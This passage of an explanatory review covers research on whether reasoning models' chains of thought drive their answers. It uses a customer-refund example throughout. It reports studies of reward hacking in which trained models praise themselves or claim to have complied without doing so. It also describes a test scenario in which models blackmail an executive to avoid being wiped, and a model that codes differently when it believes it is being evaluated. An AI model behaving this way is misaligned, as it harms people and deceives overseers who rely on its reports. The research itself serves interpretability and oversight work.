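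GPT-5.1, a newer model, shows a more extreme pattern in DERELAB, the test with invented objects and rules that allow exceptions. Sadhu and colleagues found that the model was right about 97% of the time when a new fact supported a conclusion it had accepted, but 3.5% of the time when the fact overturned that conclusion. The model could not have learned any beliefs about these objects in training. Unless it misunderstood how the exceptions worked, it was holding on to its own previous answer in the conversation.

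### A familiar solution

A model may also recognise a problem as one of a well-known type and apply the usual solution, even after it has noted a condition that makes that solution wrong. Jang and colleagues, who wrote the puzzle about permanently infertile rabbits, call this reasoning rigidity. They describe three forms:

- *Interpretation overload*: the model reinterprets a condition instead of accepting its plain meaning, as with the infertile rabbits.
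- *Input distrust*: the model decides that the condition must be a mistake. One prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model took this for a typo and solved the classic puzzle.
- *Partial instruction attention*: the model acts on only some of the instructions, typically the later or more prominent ones.

Reinterpretations and suspected typos leave traces in the text, so a reader can look for them. The kettle reasoning has neither.

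Four of the tested models can answer with or without extended reasoning. The table gives their accuracy on altered puzzles, counting only attempts in which the model registered the altered condition.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 69% |

The 80 puzzles are variations on only ten originals, so the size of the drop may depend as much on those ten as on the models. The direction of the change is still informative, because reasoning should not worsen an answer fixed in advance. To see where the reasoning went wrong, Jang and colleagues measured the share of paragraphs that resembled the standard solution more than the correct one. Accuracy held up until that share reached about 40% and then fell sharply. In reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, the share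 grew as the reasoning continued.

Stopping Qwen3-32B early gave similar results. A limit of 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on altered competition problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered it from 73% to 29% on the original problems, which need longer working. So on some altered problems, the model could reach the right answer early and then reasoned its way back to the familiar one. Telling it that the problem contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions helped a little. Among attempts in which the model registered the condition, accuracy rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the wording, though the margins of error are seven or eight points.

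The habit also appears in models from early 2026. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the dates add up without a trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were right on 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones.

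Both the original and altered riddles ask how the situation is possible. That wording suggests a trick, so some of the models' errors may come from looking for one. A memory test more directly suggests that the errors come from habit. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and checked whether it could recite the rest. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

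Extended reasoning was off in all of these tests, but *BrainBench* (2026) included some models with it on. In its category of questions that trigger a misleading default assumption, the average score was 51.7%, while Claude Opus with extended reasoning scored 87%. A strong model that reasons at length can evidently avoid the default assumption much of the time.

Qwen3-32B's results are a reason to distinguish habit from prior belief. Turning reasoning on almost eliminated the model's tendency to keep an overturned conclusion in DERELAB, where nothing is familiar, but cut its accuracy by about half on the altered puzzles. More reasoning gives a model more chances to revise its last answer when a new fact overturns it, but also more chances to return to a familiar solution. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

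### Training that rewards the mention

Developers often train models with a judge that scores each response. If mentioning an instruction raises the score, and mentioning it is easier than obeying it, training could produce models that mention instructions without obeying them. This is still a hypothesis, and the closest tests are of final responses in which a model claims to have followed its instructions.

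Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built such a fault into the reward on purpose. They trained Qwen3-4B to maximise

reward = judge's score + 0.5*b*,

where *b* is 1 if the response praises itself and 0 otherwise. After about 480 training steps, self-praise took off. The trained model scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction-following, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus and 31.7 for the original. The model didn't exploit every planted bonus, though. A reward for blessing phrases had no such effect in the same instruction-following task.

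In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained one model against a judge that could only read the responses, with no tools to check things such as word counts. They planted no bonus, but 56 of the trained model's 541 responses included a statement that it had complied, up from 1 before training, while its score for following instructions fell from 77.0 to 73.8. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes the same problem in early training runs, where responses included phrases such as "all instructions are followed". Its researchers stopped this by adding criteria that penalised such statements.

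None of this shows that training affects what a model writes in its reasoning. If the judge sees only the final response, training doesn't directly reward mentioning an instruction in the reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025) found a difference in the other direction. Six reasoning models followed instructions about their final response, such as which language to use, 57.3% of the time, but followed the same kind of instruction about their reasoning only 15.6% of the time. Obeying a format rule is different from mentioning an instruction, but this gap gives no sign that training has made models especially likely to display compliance in their reasoning.

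A proper test would run the same prompt edits on copies of a model saved at several points in its training. If the hypothesis is right, later copies will mention the edits more often without changing more of the answers that should change.

### An answer that should not have moved

An unchanged answer may be correct. The manager can test whether the model responds to the instruction at all by using requests where the instruction should determine the answer. The manager also needs requests where the instruction should make no difference, to judge whether the model keeps its answer for good reasons.

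DERELAB shows why testing a model on one kind of case isn't enough. Some of its new facts concern a different branch of the family tree of invented creatures and have no bearing on the question. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer after 36% of these irrelevant facts, while GPT-5.1 did so after fewer than 1%. But on another part of the test, GPT-5.1 was almost never right when a new fact overturned its conclusion. A researcher who tried only irrelevant facts would have mistaken its stability for good judgement.

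### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | What else could produce the same observation |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is too small to see | Over many runs, the answer's probability moves in the intended direction | A general effect of any added sentence |
| The model fixed its answer early | Forced answers stay the same before and after the reasoning takes up the edit | A correct answer to an easy question |
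| A prior belief bent the reasoning | The text argues mainly for the option the model preferred without reasoning | An early answer that the model then defends |
| The model used a familiar solution | The edit works once the same problem appears in unfamiliar terms | A rewording that makes the edit more prominent |
| Training rewarded the mention | Mentions increase during training but appropriate changes of answer do not | A general trend towards longer reasoning |
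| The answer was right | The edit changes the answers it ought to change and no others | A small effect, if the cases it ought to change are also the close ones |

An early answer and a prior belief are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because in both cases the answer is readable before the reasoning starts and the text leans towards it. They differ in whether the reasoning influences the answer. If the model keeps its answer after reading a good argument for the other side, the answer was fixed. If it switches, its own one-sided reasoning was helping to keep the answer in place. In the experiment with borrowed reasoning, Wan and colleagues saw each outcome in roughly half the cases where beliefs were strong, so neither explanation is likely to cover every unchanged answer.

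To test whether the model is repeating a familiar solution, the manager could disguise the problem. Refund disputes are common, so the model may decline late returns out of habit. The manager could rewrite the request as a dispute over an invented token that its holder must hand back within a set number of days, and replace the customer's loyalty with the holder's long membership. If the instruction changes the answer in this version but not in the kettle version, habit is the likely cause. Adding an irrelevant sentence to both versions would show whether the disguised version's answer is just easier to change.

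It can also be hard to tell a small effect from a correct answer, because the requests that loyalty should decide are usually close ones, where any push has the most effect. If the answers to those requests change, that shows the instruction works, but not that the model gave loyalty the right weight in the kettle case. If the 30-day limit is a firm rule, loyalty should have had no weight there, and the shift from 98% to 92% would be a mistake, though a single run wouldn't reveal it.

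## Steering a model by changing its reasoning

So far the manager has changed only the prompt. Someone who runs an open model can also change the reasoning, by stopping the model partway, editing what it has written and letting it continue. If that changes the answer, the answer depends at least partly on the written reasoning.

Whether changing a model's reasoning changes its answer depends heavily on the edit. When Cox and colleagues replaced the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But reasoning for the opposite answer reversed most of the models' answers about anachronisms.

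### What one sentence contributes

*Thought Branches* measures the influence of single sentences by *resampling*, which means generating the rest of the reasoning many times from a chosen point. In the main test case, an AI assistant at a fictional company reads the staff's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the assistant. For each of four open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

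To score a sentence, they keep everything before it and let the model write something else in its place. They set aside continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the old one, then compare the outcomes with those of runs that keep the original sentence:

importance = Σ<sub>a</sub> *P*<sub>without</sub>(*a*) ln(*P*<sub>without</sub>(*a*) / *P*<sub>with</sub>(*a*))

Here *a* ranges over the possible outcomes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is 0 when the sentence makes no difference. If a decision between two outcomes starts at 50–50, a shift of 2 percentage points gives a KL of about 0.001, and a shift of 20 points gives about 0.08.

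A sentence can look unimportant only because the model repeats its idea a few lines later. The researchers therefore also measure *resilience*. They resample from the sentence's position and find the closest match in the new text. If the match is close, they resample again from there, and they count the rounds until the idea no longer reappears. A stricter importance score uses only the continuations in which the idea never reappears.

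On the stricter score, sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect. Their KL was about 0.001–0.003, which would be a shift of 2 to 4 points in the 50–50 example, and these sentences disappeared after one to four rounds. Sentences that set out a plan, such as sending the executive a threat, had a larger effect. On the simpler score, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important.

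These results make it doubtful that the models chose blackmail in order to survive, which is what someone reading the transcripts would probably conclude. Survival could still be the motive, because the prompt describes the planned wipe and a model could act on that without writing about survival. The result for plans is less informative than it looks, because the stricter score keeps only runs in which no similar plan reappears, and a run that contains no plan for blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail.

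### Adding a sentence

The researchers then tried to discourage blackmail by inserting short sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. An edit is *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and *off-policy* otherwise. For on-policy edits, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and picked one with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different context.

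Off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated it. The researchers also classified what happened in the text immediately around each insertion:

| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledgment | Plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
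| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

"Acknowledgment" means that the model refers to the inserted sentence but keeps its original approach, as in the kettle case. "Plan shift" means that the model substantially changes its approach.

Handwritten sentences led to a new plan almost as often as resampled ones but had little effect on the final decision, perhaps partly because a new plan is not always a better one. In one example, the inserted sentence was a question about whether this was the right approach, and the model went from thinking about the executive's passcode to considering telling his colleagues about the affair. Someone judging the edit only by the next few lines of reasoning would have called it a success.

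The advantage of resampled sentences did not carry over fully to maths problems, where the model ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones. A correction to a calculation makes sense whoever wrote it, but a general expression of doubt may need to fit the surrounding argument.

### Repeated insertions

In 2026 other researchers reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They compared three ways of editing a chain of thought as the model writes it:

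- inserting a fixed piece of steering text at random positions
- replacing a warning phrase with fixed text whenever the phrase appears
- going back to just before a warning phrase and regenerating until the phrase is gone, with up to ten attempts

The researchers tried these methods on the blackmail scenario, on a task where the model could cheat, and on a model trained to write code differently when it thinks someone is evaluating it. Random insertion generally worked best, although replacing warning phrases worked better against cheating. Regenerating, also called resampling, did not help.

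The two studies used that word for different things. *Thought Branches* chose a new sentence with a particular meaning, and so added a doubt to the reasoning. The later method only removed a phrase. A model that cannot write "leverage" can describe the same plan in other words, and the resilience results suggest that it often will. So the later method's failure doesn't contradict the earlier one's success.

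The number of insertions may explain part of the remaining disagreement, which is about text the model would not have written itself. *Thought Branches* tested insertions at single positions, while the later study could insert its text repeatedly, about once every tenth of the reasoning. If each insertion independently had a 20% chance of changing the outcome, the chance that at least one of ten would change it would be 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%.

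The inserted text also differed. A typical handwritten sentence in *Thought Branches* only expressed uncertainty. The steering text for evaluation awareness stated that the model was in real use, not in a test, which settles the question if the model accepts it. Neither group tried the other's sentences, so we can't tell which difference matters more.

The later study also found that inserting text into the reasoning raised the success rate above what prompting alone achieved, even after the researchers had searched for the best sentence to add to the prompt. But they tried each wording in only about five runs, so a longer search might have found a better prompt.

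### Why a model may carry on regardless

A model can also return to its original answer after its reasoning is edited. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit, ranging from random characters to a false mathematical fact, at five points in the reasoning of nine open models. In most cases, the models still reached the correct answer in at least five of eight continuations. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and larger models recovered better.

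Recovery often began with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check", and recovering from irrelevant or misleading text sometimes more than tripled the length of the reasoning. When another model paraphrased the reasoning without changing its content, these phrases became rarer and accuracy fell. An edit can therefore affect the answer through its style as well as its meaning.

The researchers used only problems that every model had originally solved, so there was always a correct answer to return to. If someone inserted "this return came after 25 days" into the kettle reasoning, the model could reread the prompt and correct the error, but it has no such check for a sentence about how much loyalty should count.

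Models seem to recover without recognising that someone has edited their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open models that their reasoning might have been changed and asked whether it had. Accuracy was modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often indistinguishable from it, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance. When told that a step had been added, they could often find it if it was irrelevant, but they almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step.

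Some measures of faithfulness penalise a model for keeping its answer after its reasoning is edited, even though the model may be right to keep it. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) started the reasoning of 12 open models with a plausible but flawed argument for a different answer. It counted an output as faithful only if the model's reasoning and answer were coherent and the inserted argument changed at least one of them. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. Most of these failed because they were incoherent, for example because the model abandoned the inserted argument without explaining why. But a model that identified the flaw and returned to its correct answer would also fail, because the argument had changed neither its conclusion nor its answer.

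### A hint that works through the text

The transplant experiment in *Thought Branches* measures how much of a hint's influence passes through the written reasoning. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong option. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that option at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they took one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

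They moved longer and longer parts of that reasoning to a prompt without the hint and let the model finish each one 100 times, a method Linzmayer and Elhadad later applied to medical questions. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as these parts got longer, so the reasoning had carried the hint's influence into the new prompt.

The researchers call this *nudged reasoning*. In their view, the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the model is not simply defending an answer it has already chosen. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint, which directly supports this view and suggests the hint made the model less likely to question itself.

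The gradual curve is weaker evidence against an answer fixed at the start. It shows how persuasive each part of the text is to a model that has not seen the hint. If the hinted model had settled on the professor's option immediately and then argued for it one sentence at a time, the curve could look the same. Finding out when the hinted model settled would have required forcing early answers with the hint still in the prompt. The experiment does show that the text can affect a model's answer, because the unhinted model followed it.

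A further experiment found a similar influence in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B judged the same CVs under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. Remarks in its reasoning that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a "yes", by 7.5 percentage points for one CV. On average, differences in the kinds of sentence in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the gap between Black female and White male candidates. That figure comes from a statistical model of the transcripts rather than resampling, so it is weaker evidence of causation. The relationship was also statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs.

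### Verdicts that follow swapped reasoning

When a model is trained to explain before it decides, its written reasoning can determine its answer almost completely. In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge whether someone had altered a photo with an AI image editor. One version wrote its reasoning first, including the coordinates of suspicious regions, and then gave its verdict. They replaced this reasoning with text the model had written about a different image.

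The borrowed reasoning determined the model's answer almost regardless of the image it was shown. When the reasoning came from a photo the model had judged authentic, the model called all 3,900 test images authentic. When it came from an altered image, the model called all of them edited. A version trained further with reinforcement learning followed the reasoning from an altered image slightly less often, calling 91.0% of the altered images and 87.8% of the authentic photos edited.

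Part of this effect may be copying. The training texts for authentic photos end with the conclusion that there is no evidence of an edit, and those for altered images end with the conclusion that the cues indicate one, so the swapped text probably contained a verdict that the model could repeat. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the swap with the closing sentence removed.

The model's verdict also seems to be set well before the closing sentence. When its first claim cited a region of the image, it ended with "edited" 96.5% of the time. In the training texts for altered images, the claims always cited regions, so the opening words may have led the model to write one kind of text and then give the matching verdict.

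This detector meets the standard of causal faithfulness, but making an answer depend on the reasoning is useful only if the reasoning is good. The detector's AUC was 53.1%, barely better than guessing, compared with 93.1% for a version that gave only a verdict and the edited regions. When Nguyen and colleagues moved the verdict before the reasoning and gave the verdict more weight in training, the AUC recovered to 87.2%.

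### Evidence that arrives after the conclusion

Suppose the model has already written that the kettle was returned after 41 days and must be refused, and the manager then discovers that the courier delivered it three weeks late. If the manager adds the corrected date to the prompt but leaves the old reasoning in place, the two conflict, and the model's answer can follow only one of them. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) tested this kind of conflict with questions about short passages of text.

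Each passage had two versions with different answers, which could differ, for example, in a celebrity's birthplace. A model reasoned from one version and then had to answer when given the other, the current passage. In one arrangement, the old reasoning stayed in the model's own thinking, and the model answered immediately after it. In the other, a separate call gave the model the question, the old reasoning and then the current passage. The table shows how often the answer followed the current passage.

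| Model and questions | Continuing the old reasoning | Separate call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MuSiQue | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 10.7% | 40.7% |

The separate call raised the rate by 30 to 61 percentage points. When the passage and the old reasoning agreed, the separate call reduced accuracy little or not at all. Deleting the reasoning lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both set-ups, so a deletion test would not have shown that the model followed its reasoning far more with the separate call.

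Much of the gain came from the order of the text. When the separate call put the old reasoning last, after the passage, Gemma and Qwen lost 60–91% of the improvement. GPT-OSS lost much less, so its gain came more from moving the old reasoning out of the model's own thinking, or from changing the instruction.

Li and colleagues also tried two other ways to correct Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA. Telling the model to check the old reasoning against the passage did not help, and it followed the passage in only 12.9% of conflicts. When the model reasoned afresh, with the old reasoning presented as notes that might be wrong, it followed the passage in 86.6% of conflicts, close to the 90.2% accuracy of its original reasoning. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the checking instruction, because the model had to give a short answer immediately, without room to write out a check.

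Evidence was most useful before the model had written anything. Most passages in the ordinary version of the task were irrelevant. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-8B gave the exact answer to 35.0% of questions when given all the passages. Removing the irrelevant passages when the model answered raised this to 39.5%, and removing them before the model reasoned raised it to 47.0%.

The effect may be smaller in other settings. Li and colleagues kept only cases in which the old reasoning clearly stated the outdated answer, which makes copying easy. For two of the Qwen models, the last line of the reasoning improved accuracy almost as much as the whole text did. Adding irrelevant passages also weakened the separate call, lowering Qwen3-14B's rate on HotpotQA from 60.1% to 45.5%.

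### Editing a description of the activations

Researchers can also change reasoning without touching its words. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, uses a pair of models, one of which describes another model's activations in ordinary language while the other rebuilds activations from the description. The last paragraph of a description predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko takes points where Qwen3-1.7B is about to question its own work, and replaces that prediction with one that it will carry on with the solution. If *R* is the model that rebuilds activations, the edit gives a direction

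*δ* = *R*(edited description) − *R*(original description),

which Vitenko adds to the activations. Steering along a probe direction pushes the model towards a particular answer, whereas this method tries to change how it reasons.

A small push at a single point had roughly the intended effect. The table shows the share of next paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait".

| Change to the activations | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
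|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit that predicts doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit that predicts continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Vitenko then averaged the "continuing" edits from 35 points in one chain of thought and added the result at paragraph breaks in new problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this shortened the output by 45.8% but lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. Some answers may still have changed from right to wrong, and others from wrong to right.

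Accuracy fell more on harder problems, where more of the checking may be necessary. It dropped by 3.1 points on a more difficult set and by 7.0 on competition problems. Larger models, up to 235 billion parameters, also lost 3.2 to 5.6 points on competition problems. On GSM8K, asking for a concise solution shortened the output by 34.9% with no clear loss of accuracy, so the more complicated method gained only a little. Vitenko did not test whether handwritten descriptions would have worked as well as descriptions of real activations.

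Injecting a concept into a model can also override an instruction in the text. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that was asked to write a haiku about a quark while the researchers injected the concept "antibiotic". When they warned it about the true topic, it falsely reasoned that the user had first asked for a quark and then corrected the request to antibiotics, and it wrote about antibiotics. In other runs, it falsely reasoned that the user had originally asked for the injected topic, and it still wrote about that topic. The warning changed the model's explanation but not the topic of its haiku, because the injection was still active.

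### Changing the refund decision

The easiest improvement for the manager is to put every relevant fact and instruction into the prompt before the model starts to reason. A similar change of order helped model judges, which had to record their evidence before stating a preference. If the courier's corrected date arrives later, the manager should have the model reason again from the full request. The manager can leave the old reasoning out of the new prompt or include it as notes that may be outdated. If reasoning again is too expensive, a separate call with the new date at the end is a reasonable substitute.

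Inserting sentences into the reasoning is mainly an option for people who run open models. Napa and colleagues note that the interfaces to leading commercial models don't let users write part of the chain of thought. Someone who can insert sentences should count refunds over many runs with the new sentence, then compare that with the count when an irrelevant sentence is inserted at the same points. The next few lines of reasoning are a poor substitute for these counts, because handwritten sentences in the blackmail scenario changed the immediate plan about two-thirds of the time but rarely changed the outcome.

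Resampling can also test the sentence that prompted the manager's question, in which the model writes that nine years count in the customer's favour. The manager could generate 100 continuations that keep the sentence and 100 in which the model writes something else at that point, whether or not it returns to loyalty later. If 5 of the first group and 4 of the second end in a refund, there is no sign that writing the sentence affected the decision. Loyalty could still have influenced the decision, because the instruction remains in the prompt and the model can respond to it without mentioning it. Only the earlier comparison of the old and new prompts can measure that influence.
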